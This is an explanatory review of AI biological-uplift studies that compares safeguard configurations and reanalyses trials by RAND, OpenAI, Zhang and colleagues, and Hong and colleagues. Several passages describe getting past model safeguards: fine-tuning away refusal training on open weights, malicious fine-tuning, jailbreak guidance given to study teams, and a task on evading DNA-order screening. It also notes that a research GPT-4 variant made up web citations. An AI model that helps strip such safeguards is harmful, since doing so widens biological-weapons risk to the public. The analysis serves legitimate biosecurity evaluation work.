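# Which AI Model a Biological Uplift Study Measures, and When Open-Weight Models Catch Up

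## How safeguards come between a model's ability and a study's result

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text, including a good deal about biology. People worry that this knowledge could help someone make a biological weapon they could not have made alone. In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped prepare.

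Uplift studies measure how much an AI model helps people with a task. Researchers give the same task to two similar groups, one with only the internet and the other with the internet and a model. Uplift is how much better the group with the model does. The cleanest designs assign people to the groups at random, so a difference too large to be luck can be attributed to the model.

Studies rarely test the dangerous task itself, because research on real weapons work could break national security law or treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention. Instead, researchers often use what Bengio and colleagues call "benign proxy tasks", which are similar but harmless procedures such as growing low-risk bacteria. Other studies involve only written work. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, in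 which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon and biodefence experts graded the drafts.

"Plus an AI model" can mean that the volunteers had the chatbot any customer gets, a version with some of its protections switched off, or one that was never trained to refuse anything. These can give very different results even when the underlying model is the same.

### One effect, three numbers

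Safeguards aside, two studies can look further apart than they are simply because they report different statistics. Suppose 10% of a study's internet-only group finish the task and 20% of the group with the model do. The second rate divided by the first is 2, which papers often call a risk ratio even when the "risk" is success. The difference between the rates is a gain of 10 percentage points. The odds ratio uses odds, which are successes divided by failures. The group with the model has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25, and the internet-only group has odds of 10 to 90, or one ninth, so the odds ratio is 2.25.

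In general, if p is the success rate with the model and q the rate without it:

- ratio = p / q
- gain = p − q
- odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)]

The ratio and the odds ratio are nearly equal when success is rare, but they can differ widely when it is common. A rise from 1% to 2% has a ratio of 2 and an odds ratio of 2.02. A rise from 40% to 80% also has a ratio of 2, but its odds ratio is 6, which does not mean people are six times as likely to succeed. The gain is 1 percentage point in the first case and 40 in the second, and it may matter most for estimating risk because it gives the number of extra successes for every hundred people who try. The success rate without help also limits the ratio. If 60% of people succeed without help, no model can raise the ratio above 1.67.

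Published studies use different measures, sometimes more than one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports risk ratios for finishing a task and odds ratios for getting further through its steps. The headline figure in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate. The safest approach is to find the two underlying percentages and redo the division.

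### From what a model has learned to what a user gets

Everything a model has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numerical parameters that training adjusts. The provider of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, and users can reach them only through the provider's service. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues therefore distinguish safeguards that developers have "baked into the model parameters" from the filters and monitors that a provider runs around a model in use.

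The deepest layer of safeguards is in the training data, because a model has trouble providing information missing from that data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several fairly small models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material on dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications). The filtered models did as well as the others on general tests but much worse on questions used as a proxy for biothreat knowledge. When the researchers tried to restore that knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training, the filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after the main training.

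This result is striking, but it has two limits. The filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it with the question, for instance through a search tool. The models were also far from the frontier, with 6.9 billion parameters and modest training, so we don't yet know how well the method works on a much larger and more capable model.

The next safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. It changes the weights, so every copy of them includes it. For some years, models trained this way roughly either answered or refused, but more recent training also allows partial answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. During training, each answer to a sensitive request gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1,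 and the reward is h × s. A clearly unsafe answer has s = 0, so it earns no reward, however useful it is. The model therefore learns to be as helpful as it can within the safety limit, often by giving a general explanation that leaves out the operational detail.

A volunteer in an uplift study can get sensible answers and no refusals, yet still receive much less help than the model is able to give. Counting refusals would not reveal this gap. Safeguards can also vary by user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model with a stricter refusal boundary for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, so results from volunteers who have not been flagged may not show how much help those users would get.

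Safety classifiers are filters that the provider runs separately from the model. Anthropic's classifiers monitor both questions and answers in real time and block a narrow class of harmful information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also lists access controls that determine which accounts can be exempt from them, threat intelligence, and rapid responses to newly found ways around the classifiers. OpenAI describes similar safeguards against misuse in hacking, with offline detection to back up refusals and classifiers.

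Safeguards can lower a model's score without changing the ability in its weights. In June 2026, Anthropic presented two configurations of one model with identical weights: Mythos 5, for vetted partners, and Fable 5, for general release with additional safeguards. Fable 5 scores about the same as Mythos 5 except where its classifiers trigger, and there it scores about as well as Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

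Finally, a user's lack of skill can keep a model's full ability from showing in a study's result. Elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and effort that draw out what a model can do, takes skill that novices tend to lack. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, and Hong and colleagues report that their volunteers struggled to get accurate answers for specific tasks. This lack of skill lowers a study's result in much the same way as a safeguard, even when researchers have switched every safeguard off. The effect will probably shrink as people get used to the tools.

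Publishing the weights changes this picture layer by layer:

- Filtered training data mostly keeps its effect, since the knowledge is simply absent, though users can still supply documents.
- Refusal training comes with the download but does not bind the person who downloads it. O'Brien and colleagues note that others have consistently undone existing attempts to make such training tamper-resistant, with several hundred steps of further training or fewer.
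- Classifiers, account checks and monitoring stay behind on the provider's computers. A developer can offer a filter for people to run themselves, and nobody has to run it.
- The user's skill, or lack of it, is unaffected.

Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that motivated people can still find copies and that a developer cannot make anyone install a fix. The provider of a closed model, by contrast, can tighten its classifiers for every user at once.

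### Five configurations a study may test

A model configuration is the exact version of a model used in a test, defined by its snapshot (a copy saved at some point in training), refusal training, filters and tools. In studies of dangerous biology, configurations fall into five cases. Any filtering of the training data affects all five, unless someone has since restored the missing knowledge.

| Configuration | Safeguards in force | What a result is evidence of |
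|---|---|---|
| Deployed product | Refusal training, classifiers, account checks | Present risk from that product |
| Model with classifiers off | Refusal training | Underlying ability, minus whatever the model itself declines or waters down |
| Helpful-only model | None | Underlying ability |
| Open-weight model as released | Refusal training | Risk after an open release, from people who use the model as it comes |
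| Open-weight model after modification | None that the user cannot remove or replace | Risk after an open release, from people willing to put in work |

A model with its classifiers off can still refuse harmful requests. A helpful-only model also lacks these outer filters, but it has been trained to follow instructions and never to refuse harmful ones. The two are easy to confuse, and short descriptions often don't make clear which one a study used. Anthropic writes of giving volunteers Claude "with safeguards removed", which sounds as if it covers both the classifiers and the trained refusals. Hong and colleagues write that their models did not have safety classifiers enabled, which alone does not settle whether the models could still refuse.

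In the Opus 5 document, Anthropic tests the final snapshot with safeguards on unless it specifies otherwise, so a reader who assumes that a safety test must have used the helpful-only version would often be wrong. OpenAI tried to trick GPT-6 Astra into giving harmful answers with the model's production safeguards off, and described this as a measure of one layer of protection. This classifiers-off test measures how firmly the model refuses, and gives little information about how much biology it knows.

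Someone who modifies an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing, to be better at the harmful task, or both. Evaluators call this malicious fine-tuning when they do it to find out how dangerous a model could become. A modified model can therefore be more capable than a helpful-only version of the same weights. Many users will have neither the skill nor the motive for this work, as Bengio and colleagues say, so the unmodified version is still a fair guide to what most downloaders have, but a poor guide to what the few people the studies are about might have.

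### The argument, and the sceptic's reply

Uplift studies of deployed products may understate what models can do, because safeguards block help that the models could otherwise give. If they do, and open-weight models later reach the same ability, a reassuring result from a product study will hold only until then, because no one can enforce safeguards on open-weight models.

Suppose the invented study had a third group, and 10% of participants succeeded with the internet alone, 12% with the deployed product, and 20% with a helpful-only version of the same model. A study of the product would find a gain of 2 points, which would be indistinguishable from no effect with a hundred people in each group. Without the safeguards, the model would add another 8 points.

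Suppose instead that the helpful-only group had also managed just 12%. Then the safeguards would have hidden nothing, and the model would not have been much use for the task. The product study's result would be the same in both cases, so we can say only that such studies *may* understate ability. A stronger claim requires either a helpful-only result for comparison or good evidence that the safeguards got in the volunteers' way.

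Some evidence suggests that safeguards did not greatly reduce measured uplift, at least with models from 2025. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. This makes it less likely that the study greatly understated uplift, but perhaps doesn't rule it out, because a novice who gets a vague answer to a technical question may not know that a better one existed.

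The claim that open-weight models catch up needs separate evidence. They have to catch up in biology specifically. A model can match others on general tests but still lag in biology, particularly if its developer filtered the training data. People with ordinary elicitation skills also have to be able to draw out the models' biology ability.

If, in the same invented example, 20% succeed with the helpful-only model and 12% with the product, a sceptic can fairly object that the helpful-only result overstates what the public can get today by 8 points, because the public has no access to that model. Anthropic says it gives trusted parties an unsafeguarded model to assess its "maximum capabilities", and a maximum is a poor measure of present danger. However, Bengio and colleagues report that attempts to get round safeguards have been succeeding less often but still succeed at a relatively high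 rate, so the success rate for determined users of the product is probably somewhere between 12% and 20%.

The two sides can agree on every percentage because they are describing different dates. The gap between those dates is the open-weight lag, the time an open-weight model takes to reach a level of ability that a closed model already has. Even after it catches up, the risk that counts against a particular release is its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other resources already allow. If an equally capable model is already free to download, the next one adds little. Bengio and colleagues warn against taking too much comfort from this, because a series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if each is acceptable compared with the one before.

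## Finding out which version of a model a human study tested

To place a study among the five configurations, a reader has to find out which version of the model its volunteers used. The abstract rarely gives enough detail, and the answer may be in the methods section, an appendix or a footnote. In OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4, for instance, the experts who had the model used a version that never refused, while the students who had it used the ordinary version, a difference that is easy to miss.

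### Seven questions for a methods section

1. Which model did the volunteers use, and which snapshot? A name like "GPT-4" covers several versions, which may refuse different things. A dated identifier is best, and the months of testing are the next best thing.
2. Did they use the public product, or did the developer give them special access? Many researchers take a middle route and connect to the model through its provider's programming interface, which may not have the same filters as the consumer app.
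3. Were safety classifiers on?
4. Could the model itself still refuse? A statement that the model answers dangerous questions directly settles the matter.
5. Which tools did the model have? Web search and the ability to run code can make a model much more useful. Training for the volunteers matters too.
6. Were the tasks hazardous enough to trigger refusals? On textbook questions, a product and a helpful-only version of the same model should do about equally well. One good check is whether the researchers also gave the tasks to the model alone and counted how often it refused.
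7. How did the researchers score refusals? When a person is using the model, a refusal costs time and then disappears into whatever answer the person finally gives. When the model works alone, researchers have to count a refusal as a wrong answer, drop the question or try again. Counting it as wrong lowers the score even if the model knew the answer, which is the reason for refusal-corrected scores.

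Existing benchmarks are little help with questions 2 to 4. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), which tests biology assistants, reports that no existing benchmark identifies which part of the route between user and model changed the answer. The "uplift" in its title is a change in a benchmark score, with no human volunteers involved, so the term needs checking.

Papers often leave some of these questions unanswered. If a paper mentions no arrangement with the developer, readers can reasonably assume that the model could still refuse, because companies keep helpful-only versions for internal tests and trusted testers. Whether classifiers were running is harder to infer because it depends on the provider, the date and the type of account, so it is usually best to record it as unknown. Even more is uncertain when a developer tests its own unreleased model, because the snapshot may come from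 before refusal training was finished.

These gaps weaken a null result more than a positive one as evidence of the model's ability. Safeguards mostly reduce the help a model gives, so when they are unknown, a measured gain is probably a minimum, while a null result could mean either that the model couldn't help or that its safeguards stopped it from helping.

A null result with a helpful-only model is reassuring about the present risk from a product, but a gain with that model may not carry over to the product.

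### RAND's attack-planning exercise

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams of researchers to play malicious groups and plan a biological attack on paper. The 12 main teams, each with three people, were spread over four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had a model labelled LLM A, and one also had LLM B. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task.

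Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility (b) and operational feasibility (o). The main measure combined these as a geometric mean:

viability = √(b × o)

A plan that scores 3 on both has a viability of 3, while a plan that scores 5 on one and 1 on the other has a viability of 2.2. The lower score makes sense because an attack fails if either half fails.

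Plans from teams with a model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams with the internet alone. The difference of 0.22 points had a p-value of 0.64, so a gap at least this large would occur about 64% of the time if the models made no difference. Teams with LLM A averaged 3.64, and teams with LLM B averaged 2.96. The experts rated none of the plans satisfactory.

On the first of the seven questions, we know only that these were models from the summer of 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise as a test of GPT-4, but Mouton and colleagues deliberately kept both models anonymous, so it is worth checking the original study rather than relying on another paper's summary.

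The teams used a custom chat interface, so it is unclear which outer filters applied. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most of the teams using it said they went back to ordinary searching, particularly for the biology. LLM B answered more readily, though some of its users needed several attempts to get an answer. All the teams with a model had received some guidance on getting round safeguards. The researchers did not test any model without guardrails, so the study is best read as a test of deployed products, or something close to them.

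The study was also small, and Mouton and colleagues estimate that it could have detected a difference of about 1 point. Their published t-value of −0.49 implies a standard error of about 0.45 and a 95% range from roughly 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better, so the result is compatible with some real help. But an extra 0.8 points would have raised the average internet-only plan to only about 4.3, and a score of 4 on RAND's scale means a plan with multiple flaws.

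### OpenAI's test of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) came out in the same month as the RAND report and describes a trial with 100 volunteers. Fifty were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use both the internet and GPT-4.

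Each participant worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Specialists scored the answers from 1 to 10 against a detailed rubric, without knowing who had used the model. GPT-4 had no browsing or data-analysis tools.

Only the experts got the research version, which answers dangerous questions directly. The students got the standard model, equivalent to the gpt-4-0613 snapshot, and spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards. An automatic text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and about 1% of the experts', though these counts include a few technical errors. The study therefore tested something very close to a helpful-only model with the experts and something close to the product with the students.

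Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Completeness scores were 0.82 points higher for experts with GPT-4 and 0.41 points higher for students with it. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI adjusted for the number of comparisons. The adjustment is reasonable because a study that measures many things will probably find a difference somewhere by luck, but it also makes a real effect harder to detect. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if the researchers had tested nothing else.

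The study can't show whether the experts gained more because their model refused less or because of their expertise, since only experts had the research version and only students had the standard one. The experts asked more detailed questions, which may have drawn more out of the model. The research version also differed in ways unrelated to refusing, including writing longer lists and more readily citing web sources, some of which it had made up.

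### Whether refusals explain the two early results

One common-sense argument is that refusals can't be the reason both of these studies found little, because one of them used a model that didn't refuse.

The experts in OpenAI's study met almost no refusals, and their gain still fell short of statistical significance. A study can therefore fail to show uplift even when the model rarely refuses, so refusals are not a reason to dismiss all the early results.

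But the two results could have different causes. GPT-4 without refusals may have helped the experts somewhat, but 25 people in each group were too few to establish it. Refusals could then still account for much of RAND's result. Neither study's estimate is significant, but OpenAI's estimated gain of 0.88 points out of 10 is quite different from RAND's estimated loss of 0.22 out of 9. OpenAI lists access to the research version among the possible reasons its conclusions differed from RAND's.

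RAND's data are mixed on whether refusals lowered users' scores. Mouton and colleagues think LLM A's refusals probably explain why its users scored about the same as people with only the internet. But LLM B refused less, and its users did worse.

RAND also added three teams, one of which was highly experienced with language models and skilled at getting round safeguards. That team's plan scored 5.24, the highest of all 15, but the researchers concluded that this came mainly from careful reading of the academic literature. Only four experts assessed the plan, and they did so without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. An equal reduction would have put it below the best plan from the main teams, which scored 5.11.

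Several other differences could explain why the studies came out as they did:

- RAND's teams had to produce a whole plan that would work in a particular scenario, while OpenAI's volunteers answered separate questions that took about 20 to 30 minutes each. A model could help with the questions and still be of little use for the plan.
- OpenAI's graders used a rubric with correct answers, and a volunteer who missed an early step got no credit for later ones. RAND's experts made broader judgements of feasibility and then discussed them, so the two scales don't measure the same thing.
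- RAND had only four teams in its internet-only group. The researchers believe that differences in the teams' skills mattered more than whether they had a model.
- OpenAI's sample was large enough to detect only very large effects. The company points out that significance tests are built to avoid false alarms, whereas in this field a missed danger may be the costlier mistake.

Refusals therefore can't fully explain both studies' results, but the studies don't show how much refusals mattered in either one. Measuring that would require a trial in which the three groups from the earlier hypothetical example all do the same tasks.

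Both studies tested models from 2023, and RAND's researchers warned at the time that they didn't know how far those models were from being useful for such planning. Neither study should be cited as evidence about current models.

### Novices with several models from 2025

The study by Zhang and colleagues used much newer models and gave people much more time. Its 57 volunteers had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten of them, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each of them typically worked on one longer coding task, either with or without models.

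The models included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but only 11% of participants used it. Participants could switch freely between models and also use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports. They had up to 13 hours for the most involved task.

The researchers don't describe a special version of any model, so the models presumably kept their refusal training. Volunteers used them through a tool connected to several providers' models rather than through the companies' own apps, so it's unclear whether all of those apps' filters applied. The study belongs in the "deployed product" row, with the use of classifiers marked as uncertain.

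#### What "4.16 times" means

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the headline claim that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Novices were about 5% accurate without models and just over 17% accurate with them.

At 5% accuracy, the odds of a correct answer are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives odds of about 0.219, which is an accuracy of 0.219 / 1.219, or about 18%. So people with models were roughly three and a half times as accurate, and got about 13 more answers right in every hundred. The published 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, corresponds to an accuracy between about 12% and 27% from the same starting point.

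This is still a large effect, and a far clearer one than either 2024 study found. It also appears in individual tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work with viruses, novices averaged 0.051 without models and 0.277 with them, while experts using only the internet averaged 0.222. Novices with models still got most of the questions wrong.

The same review suggests that models may help more with digital work than with physical laboratory work, since the large trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant improvement in completing laboratory tasks. Classifiers probably don't explain the difference, because they were turned off in that trial.

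#### What the 89.6% figure counts

Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly hindered dangerous use, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty with them. The way they arrived at that figure makes it much weaker evidence than their conclusion suggests.

After each task, volunteers wrote at least a paragraph about how it had gone. A language model then applied the label "jailbreak difficulty" to participants whose notes described struggling with refusals or filters. It gave the label to 10.4% of participants with models, and the 89.6% is everyone else. The suggested topics for the notes included moments when a model was unhelpful or frustrating, but didn't mention refusals. The 89.6% would therefore include anyone who met a refusal, switched to another model and never wrote about it, as well as anyone who never asked for anything sensitive.

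The labels may not be very reliable either. The annotating model gave another label, "LLM refusal", to 25% of participants with models and to 22% of those without, who had no model to refuse them. The annotating model may have made mistakes, or the label may have covered something other than refusals. Either way, these labels are a poor measure of how often safeguards hindered participants.

Many of the tasks were also fairly benign, such as questions about common laboratory techniques, reading figures and searching the literature. The blog post *Novice Uplift?*, drafted with AI help, argues that only the long-form virology task was likely to trigger safeguards. That probably goes too far, because Zhang and colleagues note that models refused on other benchmarks as well. But the basic criticism is fair, because people are unlikely to complain about safeguards if they rarely ask for anything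 dangerous.

The figure suggests that safeguards caused little trouble for people doing this mix of tasks, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards would stop someone who asked for dangerous help throughout.

#### The virology task where models made no difference

The long-form virology task, a six-part design problem, was the only one of the eight benchmarks on which models gave no clear advantage. People with models averaged 0.534 and people without them averaged 0.582, a difference that was not statistically significant. About 15 people took part.

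Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit to having given everyone the published paper that the task depended on and time to study it, so even the people without models started with the most useful source. Refusals are another possible explanation, because this was among the most sensitive of the tasks. The researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for one part, and graded answers to that part on the remaining criteria.

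Refusals certainly affected a different number, the score for models working alone. The researchers ran four models ten times on each part and counted refusals as zero. Two of the four refused most or all of the prompts, which lowered the average considerably. In an invented example, if two models refused everything and the other two averaged 0.8, the reported average would be 0.4, even though none of the four scored 0.4. The novices with models beat the average for models alone on this task, but that doesn't show that they knew how to improve on what a model could do.

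Models didn't help on one other sensitive task, a coding exercise about evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders. Everyone in both groups scored zero, so the task was too hard to reveal a difference. The study's evidence for large uplift therefore comes mostly from its less sensitive tasks, and it's unclear whether product safeguards would limit uplift on more dangerous ones.

### The three studies side by side

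| | Mouton and colleagues | OpenAI | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12 teams of three, plus 3 extra teams | 50 biology PhDs and 50 students | 57 novices |
| Model | Two unnamed models from summer 2023 | GPT-4: research version for experts, gpt-4-0613 for students | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others |
| Access | Custom chat interface | Secure connection to OpenAI's servers | Tool connected to several providers' models |
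| Classifiers | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Could the model refuse? | Yes | Rarely for experts, yes for students | Yes |
| Model's tools | Unclear | None | Included Deep Research |
| Time | Up to 80 hours per person | Up to 5 hours | Up to 13 hours for the longest task |
| Hazardous tasks? | Yes | Yes | A few |
| Effect of refusals on scores | Cost people time | Cost students time | May have cost people time; counted as zero for models alone on long-form virology |
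| Result with models | 0.22 points lower out of 9, not significant | Accuracy 0.88 (experts) and 0.25 (students) points higher out of 10, not significant | Accuracy up from about 5% to over 17%; odds ratio 4.16 |
| Nearest configuration | Deployed product | Helpful-only for experts, deployed product for students | Deployed product |

### Human studies since mid-2026

Two more recent studies are harder to classify because they tested models before release. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, studied the planning of attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For the biological part, they recruited people who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject.

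The researchers compared the plans of a group that had a model from the start with those of people who had only public tools such as internet search, to measure what they call "generative" uplift. Some of the people without a model returned for a second day and revised their plans with one, which measures "revisionist" uplift. The second comparison is weaker because nobody revised a plan that day without a model, so some of the improvement could come from having another day to work on it.

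The researchers counted a gain as material only if it was both statistically significant and large enough to matter. Only the radiological plans met that standard, so the study did not confirm material uplift in biology. Gupta and colleagues state that their results informed decisions about safeguards and do not describe the deployed model, so the study shouldn't go in the product row. But we can't tell from "pre-release" alone whether the model could refuse, and until we know, the biology result is weak evidence about what the model could do without safeguards.

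The other study is much smaller. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten novices used an unreleased snapshot of a model called Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model, to write a plan for making a biological weapon. The trial involved no laboratory work. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and one participant's result was a marked outlier.

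This design is useful for judging marginal risk, but it can't measure uplift over the internet, since all 20 people in the analysis had a model. The developers nevertheless conclude that neither model gives novices material uplift. Comparing the two models can't establish that, because the study would also have found similar results for both if both had helped a great deal.

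## Reading the 2025 laboratory trial of novices

All of these studies involved work on paper or on a computer. Someone making a biological weapon would also have to succeed in a laboratory, where a person can understand a procedure and still fail to carry it out. The largest public test of whether models help with that physical work is the trial by Hong and colleagues, which the American research non-profit Active Site ran between June and August 2025.

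The trial had 153 volunteers, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks modelled on the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were cell culture, cloning and virus production. The other two were a pipetting warm-up and RNA measurement. All the materials were low-risk stand-ins.

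Volunteers got a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. They worked alone, chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

### What the trial found

The trial's main measure, chosen in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%).

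| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.76 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.06 |
| Cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.19 |
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.33 |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.29 |

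The main result depends on very few people. Only volunteers who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production. If success at virus production had been unrelated to success at cloning, only about 2% of the internet group and 3% of the model group would have completed all three tasks. The real figures are higher because the same people tended to succeed at every task, so the result depends heavily on which group a handful of them happened to join.

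Cell culture provides the best evidence that models helped. The success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher with models, with a p-value of 0.059, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, with a p-value of 0.025. That result needs some caution because excluding people after random assignment can upset the balance between the groups. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit, and did not adjust for testing several tasks.

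Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. It accounts for differences in task difficulty and volunteer skill, and uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others. For a "typical" task of this kind, it estimates a ratio of 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) and an 85.5% probability that AI models help at all.

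The 1.42 is a prediction for one more task like the five in the trial, not the effect on the whole core sequence. For the core sequence, the same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. From a starting point of 6.6%, a ratio of 1.32 would mean about two extra successes for every hundred people.

The researchers also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. The model group had a higher completion rate on every step except the final step of cloning. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, counts differently and reports 16 out of 17. Both figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead tends to reappear at every later step. A better analysis, which counts only the furthest step each person reached, puts the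 probability that models helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

The models may therefore have helped novices start and make progress without helping many more of them finish. Finishing matters most for estimating risk, although someone with more than eight weeks might eventually build on that early progress and succeed.

### Which version of the models people used

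The volunteers could use any model from the three companies and switch between them freely. At the start, the models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 became available four days before the end.

The models' safety classifiers were off, but Hong and colleagues never describe the models as helpful-only. In a companion study of forecasts, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues write that "some relevant models" had their biosecurity safeguards removed. The two accounts differ slightly, but they would be consistent if only some of the models had classifiers to begin with. However, "safeguards" could also include refusal training.

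The models probably still had their refusal training. Volunteers had a wide range of models from three companies and got GPT-5 as soon as it came out, which would have been hard to arrange if every model had to be specially trained. However, staff at all three companies helped design and run the trial, and they might have supplied a special version of one or two models. The trial fits best in the "model with classifiers off" row, with refusal training marked as probable.

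### Whether safeguards explain the result

If the models could still refuse, they may have been capable of helping but trained not to. That would make the result much less reassuring about open-weight models, because users can remove their refusal training.

The tasks make this unlikely. Volunteers were growing common cells and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease, so most of their questions would have been ordinary requests for laboratory advice. If a model refused to answer, the volunteer could ask another company's model.

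The results for the separate tasks don't fit the explanation very well either. The model group did better than the internet group at virus production and slightly worse at cloning. If refusals had been the main obstacle, we would expect models to help least with virus production, which sounds the most dangerous. Neither difference is statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence.

The problems with cloning are better documented. The task required people to work with DNA sequences and choose the right materials, and the models often got both wrong. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than those without, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says in the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were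 wrong".

A later analysis of the volunteers' chats supports this. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reports that RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. The paper concludes that a lack of hands-on know-how was not the only thing holding novices back.

Hong and colleagues recorded the chats and describe many of their features, including the number of prompts and uploaded images, but don't mention refusals in the paper or its appendices. There may still have been some, and some answers may have been deliberately vague. But OpenAI introduced its training for partial answers with GPT-5, so that training could have affected only the last two weeks of the trial.

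Safeguards are therefore a poor explanation for the lack of a clear effect. The trial also can't show how well safeguards work, because one layer was switched off and participants had little reason to trigger the other. It comes fairly close to measuring the help novices could get from these models without safeguards, at least on harmless tasks, so it is more relevant to open-weight models of similar ability than a product study would be.

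### Power, user skill and newer models

One much stronger objection is that the trial was too small for such difficult tasks. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. Because so few participants succeeded, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. Starting from 6.6%, those odds ratios correspond to success rates of about 12% and 17%, so the trial would probably have missed a near doubling of the success rate.

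The trial does count against a very large effect. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points worse with models to 6.9 points better. Even the upper end is well below both the gain of nearly 22 points that the researchers had planned for and the gain that most forecasters expected. Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. Their median forecasts were that 12% would succeed without models and 27% with them. Virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the results, with medians of 30% and 40%.

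The volunteers may also have used the models badly. Luca Righetti, another senior author of the trial, raises this possibility in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The volunteers had four hours of general training in using models. About 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although the researchers could not count images sent to Claude. Uploading images could have helped the volunteers work out why an experiment was failing.

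It's hard to say how much better skilled users would have done. People who used models more weren't clearly more successful at cell culture, but they may not have used them skillfully. Over the weeks, the volunteers became less convinced that the models were helping, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

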